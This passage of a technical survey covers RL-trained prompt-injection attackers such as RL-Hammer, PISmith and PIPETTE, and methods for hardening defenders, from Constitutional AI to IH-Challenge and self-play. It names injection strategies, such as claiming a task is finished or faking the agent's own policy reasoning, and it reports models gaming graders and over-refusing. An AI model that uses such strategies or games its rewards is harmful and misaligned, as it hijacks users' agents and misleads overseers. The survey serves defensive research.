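One solution is to train the attacker on demonstrations first, so that some of its early attempts succeed. Jailbreak-R1, a jailbreaking model from 2025, was first trained on a curated set of examples. Other researchers change the reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues have a judge model score responses between 0 and 1, so that partial compliance earns some reward. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) compare each new attack with the best one so far, which can separate better attacks from worse ones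 even when all of them fail. Their reward also depends on whether the agent finished the user's task, which favours attacks the user is less likely to notice.

### RL-Hammer

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker, RL-Hammer, trained without demonstrations. It starts as an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion weights. It receives a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, and writes an injection that a program places in a tool's output. The program then checks whether the defender called the right tool with the right details. The attacker never sees the defender's weights or token probabilities.

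Plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against an undefended Llama model but stayed near zero against defended ones. Training on the easy model first didn't help, because the attacker became too specialised to that model. Wen and colleagues instead trained the attacker against an easy and a hard defender at the same time. An attack earns the full reward for breaking both and part of the reward for breaking one. The attacker has some early successes against the easy defender, and occasionally one of those strategies also works on the hard one. They also removed the KL term, since the attacker doesn't need to remain a good general assistant. Attacks in the wrong format had kept getting longer, so they gave those no reward.

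Each run made 40 passes over 310 goals, generating eight attacks per goal in each pass, or about 99,000 attacks in total. On 100 new goals from InjecAgent, the resulting attackers succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 and 77% against Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker trained only on the easy model scored 0% against GPT-4o. InjecAgent favours the attacker because the agent has only two tools, one of which is the one the attacker wants it to use. On AgentDojo, where agents have many tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o completed the same goals only 63% of the time when they came from the user, so many of the attacks may have failed because the agent couldn't complete the goal, rather than because it resisted the attack.

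These models all date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, Shilov and colleagues used the same method against GPT-5.6 Luna, a more recent OpenAI model. Static attacks never worked, but an attacker trained on Luna succeeded on 36% of new goals. The newer model is harder to attack than the older ones.

### PISmith

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept a single defender and changed GRPO. They found that when successes are very rare, the attacker converges on the few that occur. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, then collapses. It writes nearly the same text every time and stops exploring before finding an attack that works broadly.

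PISmith therefore adds a bonus for entropy, but only when entropy falls below a set level, because a constant bonus turned the attacks into gibberish. The bonus is largest when few attacks succeed. PISmith also gives extra weight to rare successes. Without this weighting, if one attack in a group of 16 works, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 and gives each failure −0.26, so the 15 failures together count as much as the success. Yin and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because a success reveals an actual weakness while a failure rules out only one of countless wordings. PISmith multiplies the advantage of a success by a factor that rises towards a maximum, for example 5, as the success rate approaches zero.

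The attacker was a model with 4 billion weights, trained on only 100 question-answering examples and tested on 13 sets of tasks. The defender was the 8-billion-weight version of Meta-SecAlign. The table gives the attacker's average success rate per attempt.

| Attacker | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| TAP | 11% |
| PAIR | 16% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% |
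| PISmith without extra weight on successes | 57% |
| PISmith | 87% |

With ten attempts at each task, PISmith succeeded at least once on nearly every task. It did less well in the harder test on agents. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, it succeeded on 24% of attempts, and at least once in ten attempts on 38% of tasks. After Yin and colleagues added training tasks from a second benchmark, those figures rose to 52% and 75%, so the first result reflected the attacker's narrow training as much as the defender's strength.

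Neither of PISmith's changes helps if no attack ever succeeds, as in most of the *RAISED* experiments.

### Mode collapse

RL-Hammer and PISmith are both good at finding an attack that works, but little in their training favors finding a different one. If an attack succeeds on one goal by telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, the same strategy will probably work on the next goal and earn just as high a reward. This can lead to mode collapse, where the attacker converges on a few strategies and repeats them in different words. GRPO contributes to this by making successful text more likely, so the next group contains more of the same. Also, once every attack in a group succeeds, the advantages are zero again, so the group gives the attacker no signal to change.

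Wen and colleagues found that a trained RL-Hammer attacker often wraps every goal in the same opening and closing sentences, so one could discard the model and keep just the sentences. Retraining from a different random starting point can produce a different strategy, but each attacker tends to converge on one.

Researchers tried rewarding the attacker for variety, using several measures. One was BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share. The average overlap between attacks fell from 0.56 to 0.02 and the success rate stayed at 100%, but the attacker had mostly changed capital letters and swapped words around. When the reward used embeddings instead, the attacker put an irrelevant question in front of each attack and left the rest almost unchanged. This even fooled a judge model, which had given the original attacks a similarity score of 0.96 out of 1 but gave the new ones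 0.01.

All of these measures compare whole texts, but the strategy is only a small part of each text. An attacker can change the rest more easily than it can find a new way to redirect an agent. PISmith's entropy bonus has a similar weakness, because it rewards uncertainty about the next token regardless of that token's role in the attack. He et al. add that the bonus shrinks once attacks start to succeed, which is when the attacker has found something to repeat.

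Some developers vary the defenders instead, as OpenAI does by training GPT-Red against many of them. Training the attacker and defender together might also help, since old attacks should stop working as the defender learns. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that variety collapsed under GRPO in joint training too, and that two recent techniques meant to prevent the collapse failed to do so.

### When more successful attacks make a weaker defender

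Repetition among attacks does little harm if the aim is only to show that a model is vulnerable, but it may matter much more when developers train on the attacks. In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He and colleagues tested whether the attacker that breaks more tasks also produces the better training data.

Researchers ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. Both attackers trained for 250 steps, and the researchers saved every attack that worked. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs at least once and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282, even though it made twice as many attempts.

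The researchers then retrained each model on each collection, using either fine-tuning or RL. Fine-tuning taught the model to act on the attacked input as it had acted on a clean copy. RL gave a reward of 1 if the agent finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. They then tested the agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks against three attacks not used in training: TAP, an evolutionary search, and a static attack that imitates chat formatting. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for the attacker that He and colleagues later built.

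| Model and retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Only the first gap, 19 against 11, is large, and even that falls just short of the usual 5% significance level in a standard test of two proportions. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the researchers picked ones on which static attacks had already hijacked the original Qwen3-4B. So the study doesn't show that PISmith's data is generally worse than RL-Hammer's, but it does give good reason to doubt that breaking twice as many tasks makes an attacker's data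 better. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, says that when a vendor claims to have tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, customers can fairly ask how many were really the same attack.

Retraining also made the agents less useful. The original Llama model completed 39 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. It completed 15 after fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks and 29 after RL on the same attacks. Part of the apparent robustness after fine-tuning may therefore come from the agents doing less overall.

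### A dictionary of attack strategies

He and colleagues measure variety by comparing explanations of how attacks work, which makes the measure harder to satisfy by rewording. A small language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. For example, an injection might falsely state that the current task is finished, or present the attacker's request as an item on the agent's own to-do list. A single injection can use several such strategies.

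Thousands of these descriptions overlap, so the next step is to find a small set of strategies from which all of them can be built. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, which becomes one column of a matrix X. An algorithm then solves

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

D is the dictionary, and each of its 32 columns represents a strategy. Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The first term penalises combinations that reproduce the descriptions badly, and the second pushes most entries of Γ to zero, so that each description uses only a few strategies. A language model then names and defines each strategy.

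For each new attack, the program shows a grader model the five dictionary entries that best match it. The grader rates from 1 to 5 how completely those entries explain the attack, and the program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. He and colleagues first used this score to check for mode collapse. They built dictionaries from RL-Hammer's and PISmith's attacks as training went on, and measured how well each explained the chat-imitating attacks, which neither attacker had seen. If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its dictionary should explain more and more of the unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped improving, or got slightly worse, after the first 50 steps.

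PIPETTE's own attacker receives the same score as part of its reward:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \text{success} \times (1 - \text{explained})$$

A working attack earns no bonus if the dictionary fully explains it and a bonus of 1 if the dictionary can't explain it at all. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. Every 25 steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary, keeping the old strategies and adding those the dictionary explained poorly. Without the rebuilding, the attacker could find one new strategy and collect the bonus for it indefinitely. If the program dropped old strategies, the attacker could cycle through them to collect the bonus again.

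This attacker broke 70.54% of the training pairs on Qwen3-4B, slightly more than PISmith. The attacker's dictionary explained the unseen attacks much better, scoring about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Agents trained on its attacks did best in all four set-ups.

The strategy reward may not be the only reason PIPETTE's attacker found more variety. It worked on 12 task pairs at each step, while the other two attackers worked on four, so seeing more tasks may have helped. The grader is a language model, like the judge that RL-Hammer fooled with irrelevant questions, and He and colleagues have not checked its ratings against human ones. The hijacking results are better evidence than the grader's scores, because the attacker could not game them.

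### Training the defender token by token

The other half of PIPETTE addresses the loss of usefulness. With one reward for a whole task, an agent that ignores the stranger's email but never finishes the summary gets 0, and so does an agent that books the lunch. These are different mistakes, but the agent can't tell from the reward which of its actions was wrong.

PIPETTE first teaches the agent to make two checks in its reasoning before it acts: whether the latest tool output contains an instruction, and whether each planned tool call serves something the user asked for. A judge model rewards the agent for making them. The training then scores individual tokens, using the fact that during training the developer knows exactly where the injection is. A program takes each token yⱼ that the agent wrote and computes how likely the same agent would have been to write it under two different hints:

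$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H', z^{+}, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H', z^{-}, y_{<j})}$$

H′ is the input containing the injection, y₍<ⱼ₎ is what the agent has written so far, and π_θ is the agent's probability for the token. z⁺ is a hint to ignore the injection, and z⁻ is a hint to follow it.

Suppose the agent starts to call the calendar tool, and the token that opens the call has a probability of 0.02 under the first hint and 0.40 under the second. The score is log(0.02/0.40), or about −3, which strongly suggests that the token helps the attacker. A token in the summary would be more likely under the first hint and score above zero. The algorithm subtracts the average score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the advantage for the whole task. The deployed agent gets no hints. Both hints have the same format and quote the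 same injection, so any effect of the format on the score should largely cancel out.

### How well PIPETTE's agents held up

The average success rate of five kinds of static attack on AgentDojo fell from 33.3% to 0.5% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 0.4% on Llama. Iterative-adaptive attacks succeeded more often. The next table shows the percentage of the 40 hard tasks that each search hijacked within about 250 attempts, and how often the agent completed the user's task during the evolutionary search. SecOPD, another 2026 defence, trains the agent to imitate its own behaviour on a copy of the input without the injection.

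| Model and defence | TAP | Evolutionary search | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 7.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0 | 70.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's own training | 50.0 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
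| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 82.5 |

The fall from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B is impressive, but the attackers were fairly weak. A model with only 4 billion weights wrote the attacks, and nobody told it how PIPETTE works, so the attacks were iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive. An attacker that knew about the two checks could try to write injections that pass them. The comparison with Meta-SecAlign also gives PIPETTE some advantage, because PIPETTE trained on agent tasks from a benchmark that extends AgentDojo and shares some of its tools, but not its tasks, while Meta-SecAlign trained on single exchanges.

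PIPETTE had little effect on ordinary work. Of 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 60 before training and 63 after. Llama went from 39 to 40, Qwen3.6-27B from 91 to 90 and GPT-OSS-20B from 49 to 48. These changes are too small to mean much, whereas ordinary retraining caused larger losses.

He and colleagues also removed parts of the defender's training on Qwen3-4B to see what each contributed. Training with PIPETTE's attacks and a single reward per task cut the success rate of the chat-imitating attack from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the reasoning checks and token scores reduced it to 1.4%. These additions had a larger effect on usefulness, raising the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under that attack from 45.5% to 58.1%.

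PIPETTE makes only one pass, in which the attacker trains against the original model and the defender then trains on the results, so any weakness that the retraining creates goes unnoticed. A second pass may be hard to start, because an attacker that begins from the original model might almost never succeed against the hardened one, and GRPO would again have nothing to learn from.

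## How AI feedback supplies the training signal

A successful attack shows that the model failed, but developers also need an example of a good response or a way to score the model's later responses. In the email example, a short program can check whether the lunch is in the calendar. A program can't easily check whether the summary is good, or whether an answer about a dangerous chemical reveals too much, so developers need people or another model to judge those.

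In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the assistant. This usually takes tens of thousands of comparisons, and the assistant picks up any bad habits that people reward. Anthropic's early assistants often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that" to sensitive questions, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

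### Constitutional AI

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgement against a "constitution" of short written principles, 16 for each of the method's two stages. People still judged helpfulness. The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will answer almost anything:

1. Collect red-team prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote another 140,335 after seeing examples.
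2. Have the helpful model answer each prompt, criticise its own answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle, and rewrite it. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app. Its critique called this an invasion of privacy, and its revision advised against it. The model repeats this step four times per prompt.
3. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, with ordinary helpful answers mixed in.
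4. Have the fine-tuned model write two responses to each red-team prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a principle, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label.
5. Train a preference model on these 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. It learns to give any response a score.
6. Train the model from step 3 with RL, using that score as the reward.

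The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were usually less harmful than the original responses, and the first revision removed most of the harm. Large models did about as well when they revised without writing a critique first.

A preference model of this kind typically learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\log\sigma(r_A - r_B)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

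where r_A and r_B are its scores for the two responses, p is the labelled probability that A is better, and σ is a function that turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If p is 0.8, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If someone rounds the label up to 1, no gap is large enough, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the unrounded probabilities. They also tried letting the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, which made it so confident that its probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% worked best, and without a limit the trained model's responses became more extreme.

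Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons between the resulting models. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained with human labels, and the AI-feedback models were almost never evasive. But the instructions for this comparison favoured AI feedback. The researchers had told these workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless, while the human labels used for training came from an earlier period when workers often preferred evasive answers. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a better description of the goal rather than from AI judging answers better than people do.

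Too much RL made the models' responses preachy, or added assurances that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for" to almost every reply to a red-team prompt. The preference model evidently gave such phrases high scores.

These experiments did not test resistance to a determined attacker, and Bai and colleagues left that testing for later work. The crowdworkers wrote their own side of each conversation, but their task was to compare two replies at each turn, and nobody spent hundreds of attempts refining one attack. Another test used 64 fixed prompts, which were not adapted to the model's replies. The experiments are good evidence that AI feedback can make a model less harmful in conversation, but they tell us almost nothing about how it would handle adaptive attacks.

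Developers still use written rules to guide AI feedback, and the rules have become more detailed. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) counts 133 principles across a series of Anthropic papers, and 21 general safety rules that OpenAI built into its RLHF in 2024. The paper's method uses a model trained to pick the five most important rules for each pair of responses, whereas Bai and colleagues chose one at random. Anthropic still publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and developers also use constitutions to generate training data for filters.

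### How AI judges compare with human ones

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person would prefer one response with the probability that an AI judge would. Any difference between the two distorts the training objective. For many tasks the difference seems small. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which people rating summaries and helpful dialogue had no significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback, but rated the AI-feedback models as more harmless. Another 2024 study found that AI feedback sometimes made answers less correct, and recommended using both AI and human feedback.

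These experiments measured how people rated ordinary responses, so they don't show which kind of feedback makes a model harder to attack. The same 2025 review describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias, a difference that could matter a great deal under attack. Suppose human raters wrongly approve one dangerous answer in 20, at random. An attacker can't target those mistakes, and they partly cancel out in training. Now suppose an AI judge makes just as many mistakes, but only on answers written as dialogue in a play. The defender learns that such answers are acceptable, and an attacker who discovers this can use it every time.

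### Deliberative alignment

The model that Bai and colleagues trained learned the constitution's rules from thousands of scored responses, without being shown the text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of the policy itself. OpenAI first used this method for its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained without any safety data. The company puts the relevant part of the safety policy into the system prompt and has the model respond to safety-related requests, so that its chain of thought refers to the policy. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them in the prompt.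 The same reward model then supplies the reward for RL. People write the policy but don't have to write or label the responses.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user encoded a request with a simple letter-substitution cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, identified it as asking for help hiding from the police, and referred to the policy on illegal activity. It then refused. OpenAI reported that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless questions that look dangerous. All four models date from 2024, and both tests used fixed prompts.

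Researchers have since applied the method more widely. PIPETTE adapts it to prompt injection, using two checks in which an agent looks for planted instructions before it acts. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies weaker models that learned this kind of reasoning from stronger ones, and tries to make them safer by tracing unsafe behaviour back to the base model. But attackers can imitate reasoning about policies. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red learned to write search results that looked like the defender's own chain of thought, including an invented policy that some defenders then followed.

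### Safe completions

Early deliberative alignment taught the model to either comply or refuse, so its choice depended heavily on how the user phrased the request. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge but refused a slightly blunter request for the same details. In response, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) changed the training to judge the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model learns to answer fully, give only general information that the policy allows, or refuse and suggest a safe alternative. OpenAI used this training for GPT-5.

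In the RL stage, one reward model gives the response a safety score s between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score h on the same scale. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Multiplying the helpfulness score h by the safety score s means that a very helpful answer can't make up for being seriously unsafe. With invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, while a refusal that explains the problem and points to a licensed professional might earn 0.6. If the reward were the sum of the two scores, the dangerous answer would earn 1, almost as much as the 1.1 for the bare refusal.

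Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completions improved safety when the user's intent was unclear. For malicious prompts, they raised the helpfulness of safe answers by more than one point on a four-point scale, though the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's more helpful 30% of the time.

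The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed moderate or high risk, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's, although the two models differ in much more than their safety training. All these prompts came from past conversations, so the results don't show how the models would respond to someone revising a prompt to get an unsafe answer.

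### Tasks that code can grade

An AI judge can be wrong, and a model under training has every incentive to find out where. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, therefore built a training set in which a short Python program grades every response. The tasks teach the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI's ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages. The researchers define it by starting with all possible responses and working down the ranking. Let Sᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy message i, and Aᵢ the set that is still acceptable once message i has been taken into account. Then

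$$A_i = A_{i-1}\cap S_i, \quad\text{unless no response is in both sets, in which case}\quad A_i = A_{i-1}$$

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in French without revealing the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, the instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the user's request.

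Each task contains a high-priority instruction, a grader and an empty slot where the attacker puts a lower-priority message. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi", to write valid JSON (a structured data format) or to keep a password secret. Some tasks combine up to six such rules. The grader checks only the high-priority instruction, so it should work whatever the attacker writes. A language model wrote the tasks and graders, the researchers tested each grader on sample responses that should pass or fail, and people reviewed the results. The tasks are deliberately easy. If the task were to count words, an attacker could win by making the model count thousands of them, and the model would learn nothing about whom to obey.

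During training, a model without safety guardrails acts as the attacker. It proposes a message, receives the current defender's response and the grader's verdict on it, and revises the message until its budget runs out. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it keeps testing them on an improving defender.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. Its average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It also improved at things no simple program could grade, such as following a safety policy. With the policy in its system prompt, its rate of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. On an internal set of static prompt injections, its score rose from 44% to 100%. It lost some general quality, winning 66% of comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 model on typical ChatGPT requests, down from 71%.

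Guo and colleagues also tested the trained model against people who could adapt their attacks. They hired 127 remote workers and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type, split among the workers who broke it. Workers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts against the trained one (52 per assignment instead of 33). The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. This is much better evidence of robustness than a static test, but the tasks were of the same types as in training, and an attacking model trained with RL against the finished defender kept improving throughout its training.

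Code can write the responses as well as grade them. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two conflicting instructions for processing a text, each with a Python program that carries it out. Running both programs produces a correct response to each instruction, and training teaches the model to prefer the response that obeys the higher-ranking message. This method needs no model to judge the responses, but it only works for instructions that a program can carry out.

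### Attackers that score without a real failure

Even a Python grader can count the wrong things as failures. Wallace and colleagues expanded the IH-Challenge tasks to train GPT-Red, and found that their attackers often looked for ambiguous cases. One system message told the defender not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The rule wasn't meant to prevent replies in Chinese, but the grader counted the characters as a violation, so the attacker won.

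If developers then train the defender on that result, it may learn to avoid answering in Chinese. The grader's mistake, which first gave the attacker undeserved reward, would then cause the defender to refuse harmless requests.

IH-Challenge's simple tasks and tested graders were meant to prevent this, and they probably help, but the Chinese example shows that nobody can foresee every case. For jailbreaks, where a rubric measures how harmful the response is, Wallace and colleagues added two filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate or reformat it, since the attacker gains nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't look like plausible conversations. GPT-Red also gets no reward for attacks that break the rules of its threat model. The researchers inspected this enforcement and judged it highly effective, but gave no error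 rate. The plausibility filter has a drawback, because real attackers can send text that looks nothing like a normal conversation.

### Defenders that refuse or stop early

The defender can exploit the reward as well. If a task is to keep a password secret, a model can get the full reward by refusing any message that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless tasks that look like attacks. In one, the system message contains a password and a note that it isn't confidential, so the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

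They then trained the model with and without these tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100, where higher is better. "Combined and structured tasks" either have several rules at once or require an answer in a strict format.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| All except the harmless look-alikes | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
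| Combined and structured tasks only | 92.4 | 89.9 | 95.7 | 75.1 |

The model trained without the harmless look-alikes scored slightly better on robustness and safety and much worse on everything else. A developer who looked only at the first and third columns would have chosen the less useful model. Including the look-alikes works here, but they have to cover the shortcuts the defender would otherwise take. On a separate over-refusal test based on a password game, the trained model scored 90%, about the same as before training.

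Agents can also take the shortcut of stopping work as soon as a tool output looks suspicious. Rewarding them only for finishing the user's task should remove the incentive, but He et al. warn that a single reward per task can still leave agents too cautious. PIPETTE has two remedies, reasoning checks and token scores. Under the chat-imitating attack, the reasoning checks raised the share of users' tasks that Qwen3-4B completed by 11.4 percentage points, and the token scores added another 1.2.

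### Graders with the same blind spots

A grader's missed failures are harder to see than its false alarms, which the attacker exploits and developers may notice. The attacker gets no reward for causing a failure that the grader misses, so it turns to other attacks. The defender then never trains against that failure, and the training scores look excellent.

This is more likely if the grader and the defender come from the same model family, since they may have learned the same mistakes from the same data. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which asks whether different safety methods fail together, calls the defender the generator and the grader the evaluator. In Constitutional AI, the two models were closely related. Bai and colleagues found that drawing on all 16 principles, instead of using one for every comparison, made the preference model more robust. This helps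 when a principle is badly worded, but not when the feedback model can't recognise a problem under any wording.

IH-Challenge offers an indirect test of whether a copy of a model shares its blind spots. In one version, Guo and colleagues had a second copy of the trained model read each conversation and block responses that broke the hierarchy. If the copy had exactly the same blind spots, it would have blocked nothing. With the copy in place, the human attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% of assignments (31 successes) to 7.1% (19), a difference just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Judging a finished response may be easier than resisting an attack while writing one, and the copy had instructions to look for violations. But the attackers who succeeded got past both copies, and the experiment tested a filter on a finished model rather than a grader used in training.

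Checking against a different kind of judge is a more direct remedy. Yuan and colleagues' human reviewers broadly agreed with their AI graders about which model was better, but the comparison used ordinary prompts, where a shared blind spot is less likely to matter. Code graders avoid the problem on tasks that code can grade. Guo and colleagues suspect that code-graded rewards may become necessary when attacker and defender train together at large scale, because the two could otherwise drift towards outputs the grader scores highly and away from real robustness. But they left jailbreaks out of IH-Challenge because code can't grade them objectively, and GPT-Red's training on jailbreaks still depends on rubrics.

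## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

PIPETTE's single pass can't catch weaknesses that the retraining creates. Many researchers therefore repeat the cycle, and some train the attacker and defender together. Repetition makes a defender much better at resisting attackers it has trained against, but it is less clear how well it prepares the defender for new ones.

### The algorithm

```
Start with a defender D(0), an attacker A(0) and an empty archive.

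In each round n, starting from n = 1, the defender D(n-1) is frozen while the attacker A(n-1) is trained against it to produce A(n). A(n) is then run on many tasks, and the attacks that succeed and obey the threat model are archived. These new attacks are combined with older ones from the archive and with ordinary tasks. Finally, A(n) is frozen while D(n-1) is trained on this mixture to produce D(n).

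Stop when A(n) rarely succeeds or the budget runs out.

  5. Test.     Freeze the last defender. Train a new attacker
               against it from scratch.
```

In the email example, the first round might train the assistant to ignore messages claiming that the summary is already finished. The attacker might then find that listing the lunch among the assistant's own tasks works better, and the second round would train the assistant against that attack. The ordinary tasks in step 3 discourage over-refusal. The old attacks prevent forgetting, where a model loses its resistance to an attack because that attack is no longer in its training data.

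Forgetting can make the attacker and defender cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the attacker always plays rock, the defender learns to play paper. The attacker then learns scissors, the defender learns rock, and so on. Each learns to beat the other's latest strategy, but neither becomes harder to beat.

### Why the final test needs a new attacker

If the attacker stops succeeding after several rounds, the defender may have become robust, or the attacker may be stuck. The attacker starts each round with what it learned in the previous one, and mode collapse may have left it with only a few strategies, which the defender has trained on. A new attacker doesn't start with those strategies, so it may find a weakness that the old one would never have looked for. Real attackers don't have to start with them either.

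This test takes a lot of compute because it requires another full training run for the attacker. It can also make the model look more robust than it is, because a new attacker that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Training several new attackers from different starting points gives better evidence than training one.

### From human rounds to automatic ones

In 2022, people still did most of the attacking. For *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They paid contractors to write passages that the classifier wrongly let through, and built a tool that suggested changes to the wording. After adversarial training, the time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

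MART (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaced the contractors with an attacking model. The attacker trained on its own successful prompts and the defender on its own best responses. Over four rounds, the defender's rate of unsafe responses fell by up to 84.7%. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CHASE* that MART's defender learns by imitating fixed examples, whereas newer methods use RL. SEAS (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) updated both attacker and defender over three rounds, after which the defender was about as safe as GPT-4 on the researchers' tests.

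### One model in two roles

Self-play shortens a round to a single training step. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites plain requests, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious without making them harmful. As the defender, it answers each rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model then labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The training algorithm updates the shared weights using the rewards from both roles.

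The main rewards in this method, Self-RedTeam, are zero-sum, so one role gains exactly what the other loses. In the table, h is the reward for avoiding harm and f is the reward for refusing only when appropriate. Both are positive.

| Request | Response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f | −h − f |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | h − f | f − h |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f | h + f |
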